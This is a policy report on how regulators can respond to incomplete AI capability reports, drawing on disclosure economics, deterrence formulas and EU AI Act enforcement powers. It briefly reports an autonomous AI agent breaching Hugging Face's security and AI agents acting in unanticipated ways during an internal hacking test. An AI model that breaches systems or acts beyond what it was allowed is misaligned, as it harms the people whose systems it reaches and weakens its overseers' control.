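# Sanctions and pauses for incomplete AI capability reports

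## What a disclosure gap is and what can follow from one

A reporting regime is a set of rules that requires AI developers or states to tell an authority or the public about AI capabilities, risks or incidents. It usually centres on a capability report, a required account of what a model can do in dangerous areas such as hacking or weapons-making, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. California, New York and the European Union all have new regimes of this kind. Anyone who drafts a regime has to decide what happens when a report is incomplete. The response might be a letter, a fine or, at the extreme, a pause, which is an authority's order to temporarily halt a model's development, internal use or release.

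In a hypothetical case, a developer files its capability report on time. The report covers hacking but omits the developer's test of whether the model helps people make biological weapons. When an official asks about the test, the developer replies that the result was inconclusive, so there was nothing to report.

The difference between what a reporting rule requires and what the developer reported is a disclosure gap. Small changes to the facts of this case produce six kinds:

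1. No report: the developer files nothing at all.
2. A late report: everything is there, but it arrives after the model is already in use.
3. A missing part: the case as told, with one test left out.
4. A false statement: the test gave a clear and worrying result, and the developer called it inconclusive.
5. Refused access: the official asks for the test records, or for the model itself, and the developer declines.
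6. An untested capability: the developer never looked at biological weapons, and every line of the report is true.

An official can tell from a calendar that a report is late or absent. The official needs a list of what the report should contain to spot a missing part. Proving that a statement is false usually takes evidence from inside the company. An untested capability differs from the other three gaps because no one is hiding anything and the developer knows no more about the capability than the regulator does.

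### Why "complete" is hard to define

Testers find out what an AI model can do by setting it tasks, and their results depend on elicitation, the effort they make to bring out the most the model can do. They have no ledger of capabilities to check against other records, as an auditor checks a company's ledger against bank statements and invoices. Annual accounts also cover a year that is over, and although people argue about valuations, the amount of money to account for is fixed.

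McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much one part of that effort matters. Most of them work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests models. They ran up to 12 leading models on seven hard benchmarks and let each attempt run far longer than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, a typical published test stops at about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), while theirs ran to 5 million. Scores on that exam and on research-level mathematics kept rising well past the usual stopping point, and longer runs also raised cybersecurity scores. Newer models reached higher scores with the extra tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit can understate each generation by more than the last. Letting a model submit a second or a tenth answer also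 helped on every benchmark where the researchers studied it.

The methods were deliberately simple, so even these scores are a lower bound. Gains were weaker on some benchmarks, and a flat curve is hard to interpret because the model may have reached its limit or the test may have limited its performance. "Inconclusive" can therefore be an honest description of a biological weapons test, but it can also describe a test that somebody stopped early.

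*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, states that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation behind it is only a claim about one test set-up. It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which changing the elicitation on certain tasks made much more difference than moving from one model version to the next.

A model also changes after its developer has filed the report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which never became law, defined a "post-training modification" to include further training, access to new tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software. Any of these can give a model abilities that the original tests did not show. Even without such changes, one name may cover several versions. The AI Security Institute tested two versions of Anthropic's model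 Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. An accurate report on the older version would have been out of date once the newer one existed.

Where a legal duty begins only when a developer "deploys" a model or places it on the market, it may not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, and outsiders get few signals that such a model exists. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) found that California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both touch on internal use without specifying what a developer should disclose about it. They recommend that developers explain how internal models differ from public ones in areas such as cyberattack, and publish scores on key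 benchmarks at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Anthropic has shown that disclosure before release is possible by reporting a leap in Mythos's hacking ability before it released the model. But figures on internal computing would also reveal information about a developer's plans to competitors, so Charnock and colleagues want the sensitive detail to go only to regulators and trusted third parties. Under that arrangement, an omission from the public version is not a disclosure gap if the authority holds the full text.

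A rule can still use the word "complete" if it applies to the testing rather than to the capability itself. The developer would have to state which version it tested, with which tools and how large a budget, and report every result, including inconclusive ones. SB 1047 came close to this, since it would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. For tests that bear on policy, McFadyen and colleagues want a stricter standard that replaces a single score with a curve of scores against the amount of computing used. The developer's report in the invented case would be incomplete by either standard because it omitted an inconclusive test. Its excuse might hold under a rule that requires only "findings".

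A developer can satisfy this definition by running poor tests and describing them honestly. To close that loophole, a rule has to state which tests are good enough, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation as one of the field's basic problems.

### The ladder of responses

An authority that finds a gap can answer it in roughly eight ways, here in rising order of force.

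| Response | What the authority does | What the developer bears |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for the missing item or an explanation | Staff time |
| Deadline | Sets a date for a complete report | Pressure, and less room for delay |
| Publication of the failure | Names the developer and the gap | Loss of reputation and perhaps customers |
| Fine | Demands money, once or for each day of delay | The sum itself |
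| Outside evaluation | Sends its own or independent testers to the model | Loss of secrecy, and the risk of a bad result |
| Restriction | Limits who may use the model, or for what | Part of its revenue or research use |
| Pause | Halts development, internal use or release for a time | Delay, while rivals carry on |
| Withdrawal | Orders the model off the market | The product |

This order is loose. An outside evaluation may cost a developer less than a large fine, and it gives the authority the missing result, which a fine alone does not. A pause leaves the gap open but limits the harm an unknown capability could do in the meantime. This makes a pause reasonable before a model is released, but much less suitable once hospitals or banks rely on it. Because of this difficulty, SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account the risk of disrupting critical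 infrastructure.

Under a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024), developers would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up. If a filing was incomplete, officials would have notified the developer, who would have had 14 days to send a corrected version. Regulators call this a cure period, meaning time to complete a deficient report before a penalty applies. If the corrected version was still incomplete, the developer would have had another 14 days. The proposal didn't limit the number of rounds or provide for a pause after them.

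An authority moves from one rung to the next in response to a trigger, a condition written into a rule that permits or obliges it to respond in a stated way. With an automatic trigger, the response follows without a further decision by an official. For example, a developer that has not filed its report by 15 April may not release its model in May. Automatic triggers are predictable and hard to lobby against. A discretionary trigger permits the response but leaves the decision to an official or a court. This lets an official distinguish a clerical error from a cover-up, but it also allows the official not to act.

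Even with an automatic trigger, somebody has to decide that part of a report is missing, and the dispute moves to that decision. To avoid penalising trivial errors, drafters often limit action to material omissions, meaning missing information that could have changed the authority's decision. In the invented case, the authority cannot judge whether the biological weapons test was material because it has not seen the result. One solution is adverse inference, in which the authority treats the withheld result as unfavourable to the developer. This gives developers a strong incentive to hand over harmless results, but it is harsh on a developer whose test was inconclusive.

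### Missing information and findings of danger

All of these triggers depend on missing information. Others depend on a finding that a model is dangerous, and public argument often confuses the two. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and evaluation, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. That ban would have applied even if the developer had disclosed everything required. The bill's largest fines, up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model and up to 30 per cent for a later violation, would have applied only where the violation had caused injury or loss or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If a developer had only omitted information, the attorney general could still have asked a court for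 an injunction.

METR compared the safety policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine set conditions for halting release and eight for halting development. These conditions are voluntary, and they depend on tests to detect the dangers that would trigger them. Two of the nine policies with release conditions, Naver's and xAI's, had no provision for drawing out a model's full capabilities.

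In June 2026 the US government halted a leading AI model because it thought the model was dangerous. Officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its newest models, Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department then sent a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic cut off access to both to comply. Nobody seems to have accused the company of an incomplete report. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), in the Irish Times, reports, citing people close to the matter, that agencies within the same department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days earlier. Anthropic objected that rival systems could do the same thing, and a commentary in Lawfare said that, if so, the halt was an overreaction at best. Better reports would prevent some disputes over pauses, but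 this one was about how much danger justifies a pause, and it arose even though the government had tested the model itself.

The two kinds of trigger also fail in different ways. An authority that acts on missing information only needs to compare a report with a list of required disclosures, so it can move early, before anyone has proved harm. But it may halt a harmless model over careless paperwork. An authority that waits for a finding of danger avoids that mistake, but it depends on information that the developer holds.

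### Where the reporting duties came from

Proposals for reporting duties on "frontier" models, the most capable general ones, took shape in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed reporting requirements together with a supervisory authority that could punish non-compliance, or a system of licences. That October, President Biden ordered reporting without licences in the White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold above virtually every model then in use. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until federal guidance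 on such tests existed, this included the results of any testing "that the company has conducted" on help with biological weapons, so a company that had run no such test had no result to report. Commerce sent out a mandatory survey in January 2024 and that September proposed a quarterly reporting rule, which it estimated would apply to between zero and 15 companies. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He had called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation, CIO Dive reported.

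California's legislature passed SB 1047, which required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and ignored whether models were being used in risky settings. Newsom did not object to reporting itself, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". The expert group he asked for advice that month, Bommasani and colleagues, recommended a "trust but verify" approach based on published information, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reports of harmful events. SB 53, a transparency law, followed exactly a year after the veto, and the EU also published its code of practice for general-purpose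 models in 2025. Federal policy has stayed voluntary. An order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before news broke of the halt to Mythos and Fable, invites developers to give the government access to a new model 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes the order's explicit refusal to authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes an obvious weakness in this approach, that a major developer can decline to take part.

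Whether an incomplete report should lead to anything stronger than a letter depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether the threat of a sanction makes developers report more, or makes them test less and word their reports more carefully. The second is whether the triggers for a sanction apply to dangerous models or only to badly documented ones. The third is whether a coercive response settles a disagreement about what a model can do or leads to escalation, the move to more severe measures such as retaliation or, between states, force.

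## What economic models predict about penalties for incomplete reports

Economists have studied a problem much like that of an incomplete capability report since the early 1980s, in which one party knows something and another has to act without knowing it. The parties are usually a seller and a buyer, but *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) also names a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. The models predict exactly when people disclose and when a penalty changes that decision. Several of those predictions rest on assumptions that don't hold for AI.

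### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the central result with a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague, but cannot lie. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that any statement allows, the seller does best to give the true number.

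Economists use the term "unravelling" for the process in which adverse inferences from silence lead nearly everyone to disclose. Suppose that AI models' danger scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that a regulator at first assumes that any developer that reports nothing has the average score, 50. Every developer with a score below 50 then gains by reporting. The silent group now runs from 50 to 100 and averages 75, so developers between 50 and 75 report too. The average of those left rises to 87.5, and the process continues until all but the most dangerous have reported. If developers behaved like this, a regulator would need a law against lying but hardly any penalty for omissions, because the adverse inference would already give developers a reason to report.

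Milgrom reached the same result and stated explicitly that the reader must be able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know". He also found that when the reader can absorb only a few of the available results, there is an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a developer runs 40 tests and an official has time to study five, the official sees the best five. A sceptical official will assume that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, but still can't tell how bad they are.

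Unravelling also requires developers to know their own scores. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that firms with bad results can "ride on the coattails" of firms that have never tested. Suppose 25 of 100 developers on the same invented scale have run no test. The regulator can't tell an untested developer from one that is hiding a bad result, so it gives every silent developer the same score. Unravelling now stops at 66.7. Of the 75 developers that know their scores, the 50 below that figure report and the 25 above it stay silent. The silent group then contains 25 untested developers, averaging 50, and 25 with bad results, averaging 83.3. Their combined average is 66.7, so no developer has a reason to switch, and one with a score of 95 is treated as a 66.7.

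If a share u of developers is untested, the stopping point in this example is 100/(1 + √u). When only 1 per cent are untested, the stopping point is about 91, so about 9 per cent of the informed developers can still hide.

Ignorance of this kind is normal in AI. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), unexpected capabilities often come to light only after release, and current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which nobody noticed until the system was public. Inconclusive tests also give developers cover for withholding bad results. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller whose test occasionally gives no clear answer announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, and the buyer can't distinguish that silence from an honest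 inconclusive result. The developer with the inconclusive biological weapons test could be hiding a bad result or could honestly have no clear answer.

Disclosure must also do little harm. If publishing a result would help competitors or attackers, a developer's silence may only mean that it is protecting something. Gilson, in *Value Creation by Business Lawyers*, summarised work by Robert Verrecchia showing that silence is then a "noisy" signal, and added that parties who bargain face to face can use confidentiality agreements instead. A regulator can similarly take sensitive material in confidence, as Charnock and colleagues proposed for internal models. A developer that can report confidentially no longer has its strongest reason for staying silent.

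Grossman limited his result to claims that a third party can check, such as a diamond's weight. A doctor's claim to be the best in the world doesn't qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A developer's statement that its model gives "no meaningful help" with weapons is closer to the doctor's claim. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes that developers and the evaluators they hire do most of the verification of frontier models. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm doesn't know something, but point out that a state can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. If they are right, the power to demand internal records probably improves completeness more than a better reporting form does.

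Theories of product disclosure also assume that the buyer bears the harm. If someone used an AI model to start a pandemic, another company that pays for access to the model would bear only a small part of the damage, so it has little reason to avoid a developer that withholds information. An authority then has to pressure developers to disclose.

### What a fine has to outweigh

The standard condition for deterrence appears in Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, who built on earlier work by the economist Gary Becker. People break a rule when their gain is at least as large as the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. Write g for a developer's gain from withholding information, p for the probability that the authority finds out and s for the sanction. The developer reports fully when

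p × s > g

Suppose a developer would gain €200 million by leaving out a bad result, perhaps because a full report would delay a launch. If the authority has a 20 per cent chance of finding out, the sanction must exceed €1 billion for the expected sanction to outweigh the gain. EU law caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under that cap, a developer with a turnover of €30 billion would face a maximum fine of €900 million. The expected fine would then be €180 million, so the developer would still expect to gain €20 million by withholding the result.

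The authority could close this gap by raising its chance of detection from 20 per cent to a little over 22 per cent. Losses besides the fine can also close it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a further loss to the fine before multiplying by the probability of detection. If exposure would cost the illustrative developer more than €100 million in lost business, the capped fine is enough.

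The same work treats the chance of detection as a stronger deterrent than the size of the penalty. In its example, an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of finding any particular deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent, in one audit and 68.6 per cent over three annual audits. But three years is a long time in the life of an AI model, and a developer that earns most of its gain in the first months after launch will care about the 32 per cent chance of detection in a single audit.

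Some detection comes from people the developer has harmed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its security. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI revealed five days later that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test of their hacking ability. If the models had shown the same ability without reaching anyone else's systems, no victim could have reported it.

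Errors by the authority raise the sanction it needs. In an extension of their model, Kaplow and Shavell suppose that an inspector wrongly clears a guilty party with probability q₀ and wrongly condemns an innocent one with probability q₁. The expected sanction then deters only if

p × s × (1 − q₀ − q₁) > g

Inspection errors weaken deterrence because false clearances reduce the expected penalty for withholding, while false accusations mean that an honest developer may have to pay anyway. If the chance of inspection, p, is 20 per cent, and inspectors wrongly clear 20 per cent of the guilty and condemn 10 per cent of the innocent, the sanction in the example has to rise from €1 billion to about €1.43 billion to deter withholding equally well. Inspectors of capability reports are likely to make both kinds of error, because it is hard to say what a complete report contains.

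Economic models suggest that raising an already large fine can do little or nothing to improve compliance. In the classic inspection game, an authority inspects only as much as the violations it expects to find justify. Suppose it doubles the fine from €1 billion to €2 billion. Developers withhold less at first, so inspectors find fewer violations and the authority cuts its inspection rate from 20 to 10 per cent. The expected fine is then €200 million again, and developers withhold as often as before. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies the game to AI models trained to audit other models' work, calls this the "paradox of penalties". Later researchers have disputed how well the result holds in repeated games and games with more players. A law that fixed the number of inspections in advance would avoid the paradox, because the authority could no longer cut back.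 Even without the paradox, larger fines can have diminishing returns. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), a model of audits that check whether AI operators honour requests to delete data, found that fines above a certain level added little compliance.

Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, models a seller who owes damages to buyers if caught hiding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising either the damages or the chance of discovery makes the seller disclose less often. A plausible explanation is that damages act as insurance for buyers, who will then pay more for an asset the seller has said nothing about, so silence costs the seller less. A regulator's fine goes to the state and doesn't insure buyers, so the result seems a better warning about laws that let customers sue than about fines.

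Fines also have drawbacks when they work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that audits and fines increase investment in safety without public money, but reduce the profits from adopting language models, which might slow adoption. Janssen and Roy (2019), in *Regulating Product Communication*, studied fines for false claims about quality and found that higher ones can push competing firms into excessive disclosure. Extra test results wouldn't help an official who can study only five of the 40 already reported.

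Between states there is no court to collect a fine, and models of bargaining and war take the place of this condition.

### The incentive not to test

A developer can escape the deterrence condition entirely by having nothing to withhold. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, which they called paradoxical. Without a disclosure rule, buyers suspect a silent seller of hiding bad news, so sellers test to have something to show. Under a rule that sellers obey, buyers infer from silence that the seller doesn't know the product's quality, and they treat it as average.

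In a hypothetical example, a launch earns €100 million after a clean test and nothing after a bad one, and the two results are equally likely. A model that everyone knows to be untested earns the average, €50 million. If the developer must disclose the result, testing also earns €50 million on average, so even a cheap test isn't worth its cost.

If disclosure is voluntary instead and half of all developers test, the silent developers include both those that haven't tested and those with bad results. Buyers who understand this will pay a silent developer only about €33 million. A developer that tests has an even chance of receiving €100 million or €33 million, an average of about €67 million, so it gains about €33 million by testing.

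Polinsky and Shavell's general model gives a less extreme result. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm still gains from learning its product's risk because it can set a better price, but it always gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure. Firms therefore learn more when disclosure is voluntary, but they hide the unfavorable findings, whereas mandatory disclosure puts everything they learn to use. Polinsky and Shavell proved that either rule can be better for society, but they found no simple test for determining which one is.

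That ambiguity supports voluntary reporting of AI capabilities less than it may seem to. In the model, voluntary disclosure is beneficial because buyers hear more good news, but it leaves out the bad news, which a regulator worried about biological weapons needs.

Economists also disagree about whether people test too little when disclosure is voluntary. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure makes people gather too much information, and that society does better if sellers have to disclose. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, accept that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome if both sides start out equally informed. But they show that this no longer holds if owners already know more before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure is then sometimes more efficient. The second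 situation looks closer to AI, since a developer that has watched a model train for months knows more about it than any regulator.

Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was. The effect is the same because buyers expect full compensation. This result depends on the firm's ability to pay, and few developers could pay for a catastrophe.

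The strength of AI developers' incentive not to test is uncertain. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) offers a rough parallel. It suggests that developers may be more willing to host outside reviewers inside their companies if the findings stay private, although they would then face no public pressure to fix serious problems. Developers also have their own reasons to test. A hacking test, for example, gives some indication of a model's programming skill, which customers pay for. The ability to help build a biological weapon is not a selling point, so the incentive to avoid testing is probably strongest there.

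One way to keep mandatory disclosure from discouraging testing is to require a minimum set of tests as well. Polinsky and Shavell write that mandatory disclosure would not reduce testing if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out. But the real rules they cite leave gaps. US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not for longer, and they need not test whether the smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would have similar gaps and would become outdated sooner, because newer models gain more from longer test runs.

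If the rule leaves the choice of test to developers, they have reason to choose an uninformative one. *Test Design* predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. The timing of tests matters too, and METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) recommends, at a minimum, testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company.

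### Discounts, defaults and gradual escalation

A lower penalty can reward developers that correct their own reports. Kaplow and Shavell showed that an authority can reduce the sanction for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. Let p be the probability that a violator is caught, s the sanction if caught, and r the sanction for self-reporting. A violator will self-report if r is no greater than p × s, the expected sanction for staying quiet. The authority should therefore set r equal to p × s, a discount of s × (1 − p) from the full sanction.

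With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a €1 billion sanction, a developer that comes forward pays €200 million instead of the full €1 billion. That cancels the €200 million it gained by withholding the information, leaving it no better off than if it had reported fully at the start. The authority saves the cost of inspecting developers that confess. It also gets the missing result sooner, which may matter more for AI than the money saved. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about toxic spills, where an early report can limit the damage.

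The discount should shrink as the evidence grows. If a whistleblower has already handed over documents that make detection 90 per cent likely, the same formula gives €900 million. Cure periods can conflict with this principle. A developer that can wait until an official notices an omission, and then complete the report without penalty, risks nothing by withholding. In effect it gets a full discount after detection, when Kaplow and Shavell would give it almost none. Cure periods do protect developers that made honest mistakes, so a drafter could keep them for those cases and exclude omissions that the developer knew about.

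Kaplow and Shavell also explain that some people won't come forward even when the formula is right, because they may underestimate the risk of detection, know that their own risk is unusually low, or not realise that they have broken a rule. A discount for reporting also can't reveal the result of a test that nobody ran. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, meaning protection from liability for those who report, so that risks surface early enough to act on. However, a complete safe harbour would set r at zero, so a developer could withhold a result during a profitable launch and report it afterwards without penalty.

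Another approach is to change the default. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that lawmakers should sometimes set a default rule that the better-informed party dislikes, so that it has to reveal what it knows to escape the rule. For capability reports, the rule might treat every model as able to help with biological weapons, and require all the corresponding safeguards, until the developer shows otherwise. In the example of the untested launch, this default would cut the developer's earnings without a test from €50 million to nothing, and a test would become worth €50 million. The default removes the advantage of not knowing what a model can do, which a fine for hiding results can't do. But it also rewards weak tests that find nothing, so it needs a standard for the tests.

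In a 1992 book on what they called responsive regulation, Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of graduated enforcement. Regulators start with persuasion and move to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence if a firm keeps refusing to cooperate. The credible threat of losing a licence is supposed to let regulators settle most cases through persuasion. A firm that made an honest mistake gets a letter, and its reply helps the regulator distinguish it from a firm that is stalling.

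*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the market for AI models and gives its regulator a similar range of powers, from requests for voluntary pledges to audits, fines and emergency investigations. In one version, the regulator must wait three months between requests for pledges and ten months between fines, but it can open an emergency investigation at any time.

Gradual escalation works best when the regulator and the firm will deal with each other again and delay does little harm. A developer that can earn €200 million before the second warning letter arrives faces almost no sanction during that time, so the regulator needs a way to skip steps, as the simulated regulator can with its emergency investigations.

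### How often a gap means danger

The penalties considered so far have been financial. The value of a pause depends instead on how often a disclosure gap conceals a dangerous model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that probability once its inputs are supplied.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2 per cent of models are dangerous, that 60 per cent of dangerous models have a gap in their reports, and that 20 per cent of harmless ones do too. Then

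P(dangerous, given a gap) = (0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.2) = 0.012 / 0.208 ≈ 5.8%

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 12 of those 20 have gaps in their reports, as do 196 of the 980 harmless models. A rule that automatically paused every model with a gap in its report would pause 208 models, only 12 of them dangerous. It would miss the other eight dangerous models, whose reports look complete.

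A pause that costs C and fully averts a harm of H is worthwhile when 0.058 × H exceeds C, so the harm has to be more than about 17 times the cost of the pause. If the pause averts only half of the harm, the harm has to be more than about 35 times the cost.

These numbers change a great deal if the authority follows up by testing each model whose report has a gap, using a test that flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of harmless ones.

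| Evidence about the model | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance of danger | Harm must exceed the cost of a pause by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete report | 8 | 784 | 1.0% | 99 times |
| Gap | 12 | 196 | 5.8% | 17 times |
| Gap, then alarm in follow-up test | 10.8 | 19.6 | 35.5% | 2.8 times |
| Gap, then clean follow-up test | 1.2 | 176.4 | 0.7% | 148 times |

*Illustrative figures for 1,000 models; the fractions are averages.*

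With the follow-up test, the authority would pause about 30 models instead of 208 and still catch nearly 11 of the 12 dangerous models with gaps. It may need a short pause while it runs the test, but a week's delay costs much less than an open-ended one, so a smaller harm is enough to justify it. A developer's refusal to allow the test is also evidence that the model is dangerous. If nine in ten developers of dangerous models refused and only one in ten of the others did, a refusal would be as strong a sign of danger as an alarm. All this assumes that the follow-up test doesn't share the weaknesses of the original. If both stop too early to reveal what the model can do, a clean result on the second adds little evidence that the model is safe.

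The table also shows that a gap in a report changes the decision only when the possible harm is between 17 and 99 times the cost of a pause. Above that range, the authority should pause even models with complete reports, and below it, a gap alone doesn't justify a pause. People who argue for pauses because the harm could be catastrophic are therefore often arguing for pausing models even when their reports are complete.

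Clear rules and time to fix honest mistakes would make a gap in a report a stronger sign that the model is dangerous. If only 5 per cent of harmless models had gaps, instead of 20, the chance that a model with a gap was dangerous would rise to almost 20 per cent, and the harm would need to be only about five times the cost of a pause to justify one. Cure periods weaken deterrence when they forgive knowing omissions, but they also remove many innocent gaps, which would help an authority avoid pausing harmless models.

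Nobody knows what share of future models will be dangerous, how much a developer gains by hiding a result, or how likely a regulator is to notice, and economic theory can't supply these figures. They would also change once the rule existed. If gaps led automatically to pauses, developers of dangerous models would take care to file reports that looked complete. If the share of their reports with gaps fell from 60 to 20 per cent, the same as for harmless models, a gap would no longer help a regulator identify dangerous models. The arithmetic also can't settle how to weigh a small chance of mass deaths against a certain delay to a useful product, which is a political judgement.

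## What the laws in force count as incomplete, and what they allow

Under most existing laws, regulators respond to an incomplete capability report by asking questions and then imposing fines. The European Union can also restrict or withdraw a model, but missing information alone may not justify that. California, New York and Illinois cap their main fines at between $1 million and $3 million per violation, and none of them expressly allows officials to halt a model because its risk assessment is incomplete. South Korea fines a developer for a missing safety report only after the developer ignores an order. China takes unregistered services offline, although its registration rules deal more with banned content than with dangerous capabilities.

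### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, which it calls providers. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, and it sent its first requests for information that month.

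The Act leaves the details of a capability report to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can sign to show how they meet Article 55. Signatories have to assess four risks for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory that didn't assess biological weapons would break the code even if everything in its report were true. Providers that haven't signed have to show that they comply in some other way.

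A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The code allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly files an interim report. Unlike an ordinary cure period, this extension is available only to a signatory that admits its report is unfinished. The interim report must explain why the signatory judged the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The detailed record of the tests, and any reports by outside evaluators, can follow later. A model can therefore be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence behind the decision to release it.

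Formal enforcement usually starts with a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, lets the Commission ask for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The provider is responsible for any omission in the answer, even if its lawyers send it.

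A request has to specify the information sought, so its wording determines what counts as an incomplete answer. A request for all results would cover the inconclusive biological weapons test that the developer left out in the invented case, but a request for "significant findings" might not.

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information a provider supplies on request is "insufficient". The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. This is the Act's clearest trigger based on missing information, and an evaluation is the response most likely to supply the missing result. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, even if the provider's answers were complete.

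*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when it evaluates a model, ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the provider to tune the model to the test. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

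Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so an honest but careless mistake can lead to a fine. The grounds include breaking the Act's substantive rules, ignoring a request, refusing access for an evaluation and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The article doesn't require the missing information to be material, although the gravity and duration of the infringement affect the size of the fine.

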